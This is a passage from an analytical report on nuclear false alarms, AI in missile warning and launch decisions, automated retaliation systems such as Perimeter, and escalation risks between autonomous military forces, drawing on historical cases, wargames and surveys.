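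Officers suspected an error from the start because the readings that came to their screens directly from the satellites and radars were normal. The command posts also disagreed, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack. The officers still took 32 minutes to formally end the threat assessment conference, about as long as a land-based missile takes to arrive. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again.

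Brzezinski's phone call is probably the most famous story from these alarms. Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. June fits the time of the call better, because the alarm on 3 June began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington, while the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation puts the November alarm at 8.50 in the morning.

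Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the computer's information at every stage. Sagan thought officials were too easily reassured, and that they might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or relations had been worse. A test could have coincided with the false alarm, since real Soviet test launches had led to a threat assessment conference less than three months earlier, on 14 March 1980. Odom reported in a memo the next day, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), that officers had ended the conference after five minutes, when they could see that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

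Repeated false alarms can also make people slower to believe a real one. Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent this. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if a stream of faulty data had come first. An enemy who could get into the network might try to create that situation.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, compared readings from other satellites in the system and found that they agreed. But sunlight had caused false readings from the infrared sensors, so the agreement was not an independent check. The system's very high confidence level made Petrov suspicious. He also thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and radar had not detected any. He reported a false alarm, though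 he later put the odds that the warning was real at 50–50.

Chatham House thinks the alarm could easily have led to nuclear war, but it also notes that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch only once it was under attack. Under such a policy, a warning from one set of satellites would not have been enough to trigger a launch. Petrov, who is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war, made the right decision, but his superiors would have had more chances to catch the false alarm if he had not.

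Accounts of the Norwegian rocket differ even more. Scientists launched it on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the information did not reach the radar crews. The crews may have feared that a submarine had fired a single missile to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

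Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, who rated the danger three out of ten. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all and thinks officials may have staged the scene with his nuclear briefcase the next day. He says Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil, and that the system isn't designed to respond to a single missile. Some Russian officials had reason to exaggerate the danger, either to show that the country was still powerful or to protect their own branch of the military.

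The Hawaii alarm was different because the mistaken warning went to the public. Route Fifty's *Hawaii and the Horror of Human Error* (2018) does not count it as a nuclear close call. According to Shephard Media's *US defends false missile alert*, officials said that someone had pressed the wrong button during a shift change, and there was no automatic way to cancel the message. Space War's *US official defends early warning systems after Hawaii failure* reports that Representative Tulsi Gabbard phoned civil defence officials and announced the error well before the official correction. Officials can therefore know that an alarm is false long before the public does, and a foreign government watching frightened crowds might not know either.

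None of these alarms led to nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that the risk was negligible. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, there would still be an 82 per cent chance that none of them did. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and if Podvig is right, it could be far too high for some incidents.

### Whether AI can buy time

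AI could make warnings faster and more accurate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data more quickly than human analysts can. In 2024, the American defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it was a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of earlier ones, or detect unusual sensor behaviour. Such software might have caught the faulty chip in 1980.

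By Blair's timetable, satellites detect a launch within about a minute, so faster detection would save little time. Warning crews then take about three minutes to assess the launch. If software did this instantly, the president's seven minutes to decide could become ten. Officers take up to five more minutes to reach the president and advisers, and better sensors would not shorten that. Chambers and colleagues also recommend looking for signs of an attack before any launch, which could save more time if analysts could recognise those signs reliably.

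Speeding up the second check could matter more than adding minutes at the start. In the example above, the check took 8 minutes and the leader had 6 to decide. If AI cut the check to 5 minutes, the leader would know before deciding that the second sensor had found nothing, and would put the chance of a real attack at 9 per cent instead of 91.

It is hard to prove that such a system works, because no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack and developers have to train and test their software on simulations and missile tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misses fewer than one attack in 100, they would need to see it detect about 300 in a row. If the simulated attacks differed from a real one, even a perfect score would prove little about how the system would perform in a real attack. Software trained to detect simulated attacks might also have been especially easy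 to fool in November 1979, when the attack on the screen was a simulation.

Developers have far more examples of false alarms. With thousands of conference records, they could probably train software to recognise the common causes. But some of the worst alarms had causes the designers had not foreseen. In 1960, a new radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for a missile attack. Chatham House doubts that programmers can anticipate every such case, or that a system trained in one environment will necessarily work in another. Petrov was suspicious partly because he had worked on the computer's faults.

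AI could also make the checks less independent. In June 1980, officers could compare NORAD's processed data with readings directly from the sensors. If one program combined all the data into a single assessment, a fault in that program could affect all the evidence, and people tend to trust a machine's output. Engineers could avoid this by keeping the direct readings on a separate screen, as long as officers still had time to look at them.

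Even if AI did save time, the military might use that time for something other than deliberation. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of land-based missiles, and the satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30. By the end of that decade, American war plans included an option to launch while under attack. The satellites did not make that option necessary, but it would hardly have been practical with only 15 minutes' warning, since the steps before and after the president's decision take about 20 minutes in Blair's timetable. A rival might learn that the United States had bought faster software, but it could not easily tell whether the president now had longer to think. Schelling saw the same difficulty in any agreement on warning systems.

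## How threatened states change their launch rules

A government that doubts that its nuclear forces would survive an attack can build more weapons, hide them better, or change who may fire them and when. Only some of these responses leave less time to decide.

| Response | Danger it reduces | Danger it creates | Effect on decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weapons | An attack destroys the whole force | Rivals build more weapons too | Longer, if the new weapons can survive |
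| Dispersal and hiding | An attacker finds the launchers | Moving them in a crisis looks like preparation for war | Longer, once they are hidden |
| Launch on warning | An attack destroys missiles in their silos | A false alarm leads to a launch | Shorter |
| Pre-delegation | Leaders die before giving an order | An officer fires by mistake or without good reason | Longer for leaders, perhaps very short for officers |
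| Automated retaliation | Leaders die and communications fail | A fault starts a war | Longer if the system waits for explosions, almost none if it acts on warning |
| Uncrewed nuclear platforms | An attack catches crewed ones at their bases | An accident far from human control | Longer for the owner, shorter for a rival that finds one nearby |
| Earlier nuclear use | Conventional attacks wear down the force | A limited conventional strike starts a nuclear war | Shorter |

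### China's new weapons

China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019 and has about 620 today. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) attributes the increase mainly to worry that an American attack would destroy China's forces and that missile defences would stop whatever survived. Using Chinese-language sources, Zhang argues that Chinese leaders were satisfied with a force built to hit Soviet cities until they came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011.

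If Zhang is right, fear of a disarming strike has already changed the behaviour of a major nuclear power. But China's leaders settled the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016, before drone swarms and AI surveillance were prominent in the nuclear debate. Zhang's evidence is therefore stronger for the general effect of this fear than for the role of autonomous weapons. Some American officials think China wants parity with the United States or the ability to coerce its neighbours. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), such worst-case readings are possible but not necessarily the most likely.

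China has built about 350 new missile silos since 2020. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each would need about 700, even if many silos were empty. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though crews could have loaded missiles unobserved. The three largest silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which makes a disarming strike without nuclear weapons harder.

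Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less worried about survival and so less likely to overreact. Silos are an odd way to achieve this, because their positions are known. Unless China is willing to lose most of the missiles in them, it has a reason to launch them before enemy warheads arrive.

China is thought to keep nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. In a crisis, its forces would go through several alert stages before mobile launchers entered their launch sites. Each step would make the force harder to destroy, but could also look like preparation for an attack on American satellite images. Kristensen and colleagues expect any nuclear attack on China to follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time to fit the warheads. A government that feared a sudden attack by hidden drones might not count on having that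 time, and could decide to keep some missiles armed in peacetime.

### The evidence for a Chinese launch-on-warning posture

The Pentagon believes China intends to adopt launch on warning, which Chinese strategists call an "early warning counterstrike". Its evidence includes China's exercises, its large radars, its new silos, whose solid-fuel missiles can launch quickly, and its early-warning satellites, which probably numbered five by early 2025. In one exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they were. It is unclear from the published account whether their missiles were nuclear or conventional.

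Kristensen and colleagues think these facts have other possible explanations. Early warning could help China disperse its forces or, later, shoot missiles down, and a government that can launch quickly need not launch on a warning. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first. In an April 2026 report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it stated that its forces keep a "moderate" level of alert, raise it under nuclear threat and strike back if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". That wording leaves open whether missiles still in flight would count as an attack.

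How China would confirm a warning is even less clear. Before retaliating, the United States requires two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radars, to detect a missile. China has both kinds, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that it probably has no such rule. Chinese military researchers are working on software that combines readings from many sensors into a single assessment. This reduces the effect of an error in any one sensor, but officers may no longer be able to tell which sensors detected the missile. They would then lose the kind of independent check that exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

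Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing an attack. More recently, a Chinese official won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Technical papers are weak evidence of the rules officers follow, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot judge those rules with high confidence. They consider automated retaliation unlikely. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper argued against it, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

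Launch on warning is also poorly suited to the threat from autonomous weapons, because small drones and cruise missiles give much less warning than ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly to shoot them down. A government that feared such weapons could be tempted to act earlier. In 2022 a Chinese expert argued in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, that nobody can tell whether an American Tomahawk cruise missile in flight is nuclear or conventional, and that launching one might make countries consider preemptive nuclear use.

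### Perimeter and retaliation after the leaders are dead

Pre-delegation gives officers the authority to use nuclear weapons in advance, so that a country can retaliate even if its leaders are killed. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts how American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances. A president who has done so has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But an officer who has lost contact with the capital may know very little about what has happened and may think there are only minutes left to act.

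The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, partly automated the delegation of launch authority. Schwartz and Horowitz write that once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

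Accounts of the final step differ. In the version that Horowitz considers most common, Perimeter would first try to reach the Soviet General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. This version doesn't include the official in the bunker, and it is less clear who, if anyone, would have had to decide to send the order. Researchers also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. Some of the evidence comes from interviews recorded in 1990 and 1993, including one with a retired Soviet general. Some form of Perimeter may still be in use.

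The disagreement affects how dangerous Perimeter was. A false satellite warning could not have triggered it, because it waited for explosions. But a nuclear accident on Soviet soil together with a communications failure might have satisfied both of its tests. Such a failure had happened in 1961, when a single overheated motor cut all the American warning links at once. If an official in a bunker had to make the decision, they could at least have hesitated.

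The American system for sending launch orders works automatically once a person activates it, but it only transmits a decision someone has already made. In 2019, two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, proposed that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time to respond. If such a system waited for explosions before firing, a president might not need to hurry, but if it fired on warning, it could act on a false alarm with no one to question it, as the Soviet officer Petrov did when he disbelieved his computer in 1983.

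### Poseidon and other uncrewed nuclear weapons

In 2018 President Vladimir Putin spoke publicly about Status-6, a planned Russian nuclear torpedo now called Poseidon. Horowitz notes that people dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described Russia as developing nuclear-armed underwater drones.

If Russia launched Poseidon, its nuclear underwater drone, only after an attack, its leaders could wait before deciding to use it. Horowitz describes another possibility, in which the drone would spend years near the American coast. Russia could then attack quickly, and an American president who learned that the drone was close to a naval base might have only minutes to respond. The drone would have no crew to notice a fault, and Russia might struggle to recall it because radio signals barely reach a submerged vehicle.

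Uncrewed aircraft and submarines could still help a country with few nuclear weapons, because they would spend less time at bases where an enemy could destroy them. The aircraft could stay up for weeks by refuelling in the air, and the submarines would not have to return to port for food. The United States has decided against an uncrewed nuclear bomber. In 2016, while its Air Force was developing the B-21, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

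### Five nuclear states compared

Some governments reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first. This policy discourages conventional strikes on their nuclear forces, but an attack on an airfield or radar that conventional and nuclear forces share could start a nuclear war the attacker did not expect.

| State | What the government says | What outsiders know or infer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human will stay "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use | It can launch silo missiles under attack, and its submarines can wait |
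| Russia | Attacks that weaken its nuclear forces may justify a nuclear response; it has made no pledge of human control like those of other major nuclear powers | Perimeter may survive in some form; Poseidon's status is uncertain |
| China | No first use, and a moderate alert level in peacetime | The Pentagon sees a move to launch on warning; other analysts are unsure |
| Pakistan | No promise to avoid first use | It has short-range nuclear missiles that it could use against invading troops |
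| North Korea | A 2022 law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers nuclear command | Nobody outside knows whether a machine or officers with standing orders would carry this out |

Official statements can be less firm than they look. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China might use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces, according to Kristensen and colleagues. A senior US official has affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, but Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the Pentagon seems to have no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command, Futurism reports. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the pledges also lack agreed definitions.

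North Korea's law is the clearest official statement linking an attack on nuclear command to automatic retaliation. But a government that fears an attack on its leader has good reason to claim that killing the leader would not prevent retaliation, whether or not it has built a system to carry out the threat.

### Whether confident states automate less

American practice fits fairly well with Horowitz's claim that states which trust their second strike are less likely to automate dangerously. The United States has submarines that are very hard to find, and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system. But even after it had missile submarines, it kept pre-delegating launch authority and added an option to launch under attack. Confidence in a second strike may discourage automation without preventing other rules that allow hasty launches.

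Russia is harder to explain because it has a large arsenal and missile submarines, but also Perimeter and Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and so expects to depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but a state can feel inferior in conventional forces and still trust its second strike. If researchers infer a government's lack of confidence from its automation, they can't test whether lack of confidence leads states to automate. They need separate evidence of what its leaders believe.

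For decades China had a small force that a surprise attack might have destroyed, yet it stored its warheads separately from its missiles and, as far as outsiders know, built no automated system. Its leaders may have been confident in the force anyway because they thought that even a few surviving missiles would deter an attacker. Or they may have cared more about political control of the weapons than about speed.

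The type of government may matter as much as confidence. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and might prefer machines, which cannot refuse an order or join a coup. The United States, Britain and France are all democracies with missile submarines, so either democracy or confidence could explain their restraint. Horowitz expects Pakistan and North Korea to find automation relatively tempting, but almost nothing is public about how either uses AI in its nuclear forces.

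China's nuclear buildup could provide a better test of Horowitz's theory over the next decade. If he is right, Chinese leaders should become less interested in risky automation as their forces become less vulnerable to attack. If they automate launch decisions anyway, that would count against his theory. The technology will also change over that period, though, and Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest while people have little experience with a new system and still overestimate it.

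### The threat that leaves something to chance

States can also automate to frighten a rival. Schelling noticed that a threat to create a risk of nuclear war is easier to believe than a threat to start one, because starting one would ruin the country that made the threat. He compared this to two mountaineers tied together. Neither would jump off the cliff to win an argument, but one could move close enough to the edge that both might fall.

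Suppose an island is worth 1 to each of two states, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If one threatens certain war, the other has good reason to suspect a bluff. If it instead creates a 2 per cent risk of war, the other faces an expected loss of 2 if it refuses to back down, which is more than the island is worth. The threatening state runs the same risk, so it should try this only if it thinks the chance that its rival will give in is greater than two in three. Below that, its expected loss is larger than its expected gain.

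This example assumes that a rival either gives in or stands firm, but a rival that fears a disarming strike could also attack. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, if a successful first strike is worth 0.85 as much as peace, each side holds back only while the other's chance of attacking is below 15 per cent. If that chance is already 14 per cent, raising it by two points to win an island could start a war. Brinkmanship is therefore most dangerous against the states that are most afraid of losing their deterrent.

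An automated launch system could make a threat more convincing because fear of the damage from a war would not stop a computer from launching. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in three surveys. The surveys described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a public warning from Putin that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its troops.

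In one version, humans controlled the decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on. The first survey also stated that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The later surveys left this out because it might have exaggerated the effect.

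| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | British MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| What each person saw | One version | One version | Both versions, in random order |
| Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 per cent for both |
| Did it reduce support for crossing Putin's red line? | Yes; strong opposition rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent | Slightly, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
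| Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

The MPs thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The surveys did not test either explanation. The difference of nine percentage points is about ten people in a sample of 117. Each MP also saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

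Even in the automated version of the first survey, about 42 per cent of the public supported crossing the red line. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending compared with an ordinary explicit threat, so it did Russia less political harm than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected. However, *Out of the Loop* also reports that an automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vaguer threat did.

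*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an August article for a general audience, concludes that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, and that states may be tempted to build such systems for coercion. It stresses that Perimeter was defensive, whereas a state could use a new system to protect a conquest. However, the MPs did not find automated threats more credible, and the second public survey did not clearly show a greater willingness to back down. Their journal article acknowledges that the MPs' estimates suggest only limited incentives to automate.

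The biggest difference from a real crisis is that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether a computer has launch authority, or whether an officer can still switch it off. Schwartz and Horowitz think the threat would still work despite some doubt, because even a small chance that the system is on could be frightening. But a leader could then claim to have the system without building it, and rivals would learn to discount such claims.

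### Leaders who want to keep control

Most leaders have a strong reason not to build such a machine, because it might start a war they do not want. Horowitz argues that many predictions of dangerous automation ignore this. Leaders like to keep their options open, and military organisations want weapons that work, test them at length and dislike giving up control. History partly supports him. Soviet planners seem to have rejected a fully automatic Perimeter, and the United States kept crews in its nuclear bombers. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's purges of China's missile force make it unlikely that he would hand over warheads to the military in normal times.

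This argument is strong against a machine that launches by itself, but much weaker against the other changes. A president who wants to control retaliation may choose launch on warning because waiting could mean losing the ability to order it. Even a ruler who trusts nobody may delegate authority in advance for fear of being killed. A leader who keeps sole authority to launch may still rely on a single computer-generated warning, and so lack control over the information behind the decision.

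The most direct evidence against the view that leaders resist automation would be a state giving a computer the power to launch, with no person able to stop it in time. A Russian decision to leave armed Poseidons at sea for months would be nearly as strong, as would proof that North Korea had built a machine to carry out its 2022 law. Drills in which crews fired on the basis of a computer's merged assessment, without checking separate sensors, would be subtler evidence. Outsiders might never learn of such drills, so the lack of reports about them is only modestly reassuring.

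## Fighting between automated forces before any nuclear use

A leader who would never let a computer launch a nuclear weapon may be willing to let one fire a torpedo. A war between nuclear powers could therefore begin with automated forces fighting each other while every nuclear weapon stayed under human control. That fighting could damage something one side needs for nuclear retaliation, without anyone intending it.

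Rivals may start fights between automated forces because they expect nuclear weapons to keep the fighting small. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) describes two versions of it. In one, both sides trust the nuclear stalemate to limit the violence. In the other, a small fight is a form of brinkmanship, useful because it might get out of control. Johnson thinks the limit is an illusion and illustrates this with two fictional clashes over Taiwan. These scenarios can show that a path to nuclear war is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

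### Machines reacting to machines

On 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Nobody had decided to crash the market, but one investor's program had been selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, and high-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a feared military equivalent, a "flash war" that automated systems would escalate before commanders could step in.

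Speed alone would not make an exchange of fire escalate. Suppose each side's software fires 1.5 shots for every shot it receives. The tenth reply to a single stray shot would be a salvo of about 58 shots. If each reply takes two minutes, an officer who needs six minutes to intervene can stop the exchange when each salvo is still only three or four shots. If each reply takes five seconds, the tenth salvo comes within a minute. But if each side's software fires one shot for every two it receives, the exchange dies out at any speed.

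In some ways a war would be worse than the crash. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. No outside authority could pause a battle between two navies, and a sinking can't be reversed. The navies' combat software might also interact for the first time in a crisis, whereas trading programs interact every working day.

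In other ways the fighting would be slower. Ships run out of missiles, and weapons take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 200 km/h takes 15 minutes to cover 50 km, so even if software picks the target in a millisecond, a commander has most of those 15 minutes to call the drone back, provided the radio link works.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, sorts automated systems by how fast they have to decide. Defences against cyberattack, jamming and incoming missiles have to react at machine speed, so people can at most supervise them. Decoys, swarms and weapons that circle in search of a target are slow enough for people to take part in decisions. A flash war is therefore most plausible in short-range air defence and in computer networks, some of which also carry nuclear warnings and orders.

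### Attacks on equipment that nuclear forces share

According to an article in War on the Rocks, American early-warning satellites both watch for a nuclear attack and trigger defences against conventional missiles. An enemy that wanted only to hit an airfield with conventional missiles would therefore have a good reason to blind them. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls this an incidental attack, meaning a non-nuclear strike on shared sensors or communications that is intended to weaken conventional forces but also damages the victim's nuclear command system.

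The victim might respond with nuclear weapons because it fears it is about to lose them. It could also take the attack for the first stage of a nuclear one, since a nuclear attacker would want to blind the satellites too. Or it could strike the enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage to itself while it still has the sensors to do so.

Acton thinks the risk is growing because conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons are improving, nuclear command relies more on shared equipment, and the United States cut back its spare systems after the Cold War to save money. American, Russian and Chinese war plans also all envisage attacks on sensors and communications. A new weapon can turn a sensor used only for nuclear missions into a conventional target. Russian early-warning satellites may have played no part in conventional war so far, but they would probably be the best way to detect long-range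 American gliders, which ground radars can hardly see. That would give American commanders a reason to attack the satellites.

None of this requires autonomous weapons, but they could add to the risk if software ranked targets by their value in the conventional battle. A heavily used shared radar would rank near the top unless the software had been programmed to account for the radar's other uses.

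The launch rules of the country under attack matter at least as much. Acton argues that if China planned to launch while under attack, an American strike on its early-warning system could make its leaders fear losing their nuclear weapons unless they used them. Losing a radar would be less of an emergency if they planned to ride out the attack.

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the idea that a government must use its weapons or lose them, because it has many better choices than starting a nuclear war. They note that states have often attacked systems with both nuclear and conventional uses, and no nuclear war followed. Using the same launchers for both can even deter an attack, since an attacker that can't tell which launchers are nuclear can't be sure of destroying all the nuclear ones.

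This is a good reason to reject the view that such an attack would automatically lead to nuclear war. It does less to rule out a small chance of disaster, because no two nuclear powers have ever blinded each other's warning networks in a war. Kroenig and Massa nevertheless advise the United States that it can plan to attack such systems without much fear of nuclear escalation.

### Acts that no leader chose

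During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. This nearly led to American strikes on the island's air defences, according to *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022). Washington had to guess whether the Soviet leader had ordered the shootdown. If a machine had fired, Moscow might not have known the reason either. Restraint is just as hard to interpret. When an automated ship holds its fire, its opponent can't tell whether a leader wanted to calm things down or a target didn't match the ship's software settings.

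RAND's report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) explored this problem with a wargame in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, Japan and the United States held exercises early on near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. Then a Chinese AI system sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the blockade and did not know how to interpret it.

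When the blockade failed, China began a submarine campaign and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, and the fleets withdrew. If the game had continued, the American side would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

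RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Chinese side may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was fairly safe. Japan and the United States decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank the submarine.

RAND expects the least escalation when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and the most when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement, but this left China to choose when to escalate. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. That could easily fail in a real crisis, because a rival can't see a software setting. RAND thinks machines will be particularly bad at recognising an attempt to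 de-escalate.

This was one game with no comparison group, and it stopped well short of nuclear use. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames usually have few runs and uncontrolled variables, and that they push players towards action more than reality does.

Existing rules do little to clear up the confusion. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that agreements on conduct at sea either cover only vessels with crews or demand things an uncrewed vessel can't do, such as posting a lookout. In 2023, Russian pilots harassed an American drone by dumping fuel and flying in front of it, and the drone crashed into the Black Sea. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, the harassment would have broken a US–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had had a crew.

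### A naval crisis, step by step

Suppose China harasses Philippine ships in the South China Sea, the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts, and both sides have uncrewed vessels in the area. This opening comes from Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, but the steps below are invented.

| Step | What happens | What a person could still stop |
|---|---|---|
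| 1 | American commanders send underwater drones, some of them armed, to follow every submarine that leaves China's base on Hainan island | They could exempt missile submarines, if the software can recognise them |
| 2 | A drone finds a missile submarine and follows it, and its owners may not know for hours | They could recall it at its next contact, and China could complain by phone |
| 3 | Chinese escort drones, set to drive off intruders, ram it | Almost nothing, because an officer chose that setting days ago |
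| 4 | Nearby American drones classify the escorts as hostile and fire torpedoes | An officer with a working link could order a halt, but might have only seconds |
| 5 | One torpedo hits a Chinese destroyer and kills sailors | Both governments could stop here, and might have hours to talk |
| 6 | China fires on American ships, and the United States destroys a coastal radar and jams a satellite link that help guide Chinese missiles | The president could rule out targets that nuclear forces also use |
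| 7 | China's leaders have lost part of their warning network and can't reach the submarine, so they have to judge whether a disarming strike has begun | They could wait, relying on their missiles on land, and Washington could halt its attacks and tell them so |

Only steps 3 and 4 happen faster than people can react. If the Americans had left their drones unarmed or set them to retreat when rammed, the chain would probably have ended there. The later steps are all human decisions about events that the machines have made hard to explain. By step 7, every fact the Chinese leaders have fits a disarming strike, even the submarine's silence, which would be normal in peacetime.

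The first steps may be the least realistic, since a drone might soon lose the submarine. But if it did keep up, its owners might be unable to recall it in time, because long-range underwater drones have trouble communicating. The Atlantic Council notes this problem in its account of its two-day wargame on a Taiwan crisis.

### Losing machines and losing people

Sceptics reply that uncrewed forces should make escalation less likely, because the loss of a machine leaves no deaths to avenge. Lin-Greenberg tested this on 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after Katunia, a fictional country, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. The scenarios were otherwise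 identical.

All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though seven teams is a very small sample.

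A survey of 158 American military officers gave a similar result. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they favoured stronger responses after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

However, the players were planning for a superpower whose nuclear forces were never in danger. A government with fewer drones might also react more strongly to losing them, and Lin-Greenberg expects patience to run out if the losses continue.

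Treating drones as expendable can also encourage attacks on them. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were readier to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected no retaliation. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to escalate. The total risk depends on which effect is larger. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one escalated, there would be 50 per cent more serious crises.

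The main weakness of the sceptics' reply, for nuclear risk, is that it covers only the side that loses the drone. When an American drone follows a Chinese missile submarine, China has no losses to avenge, but it may still fear for its deterrent. The Americans may well react little if China sinks the drone, but if China can't find it or drive it away, the lack of a crew will not reassure Chinese leaders.

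### What recent drone wars show

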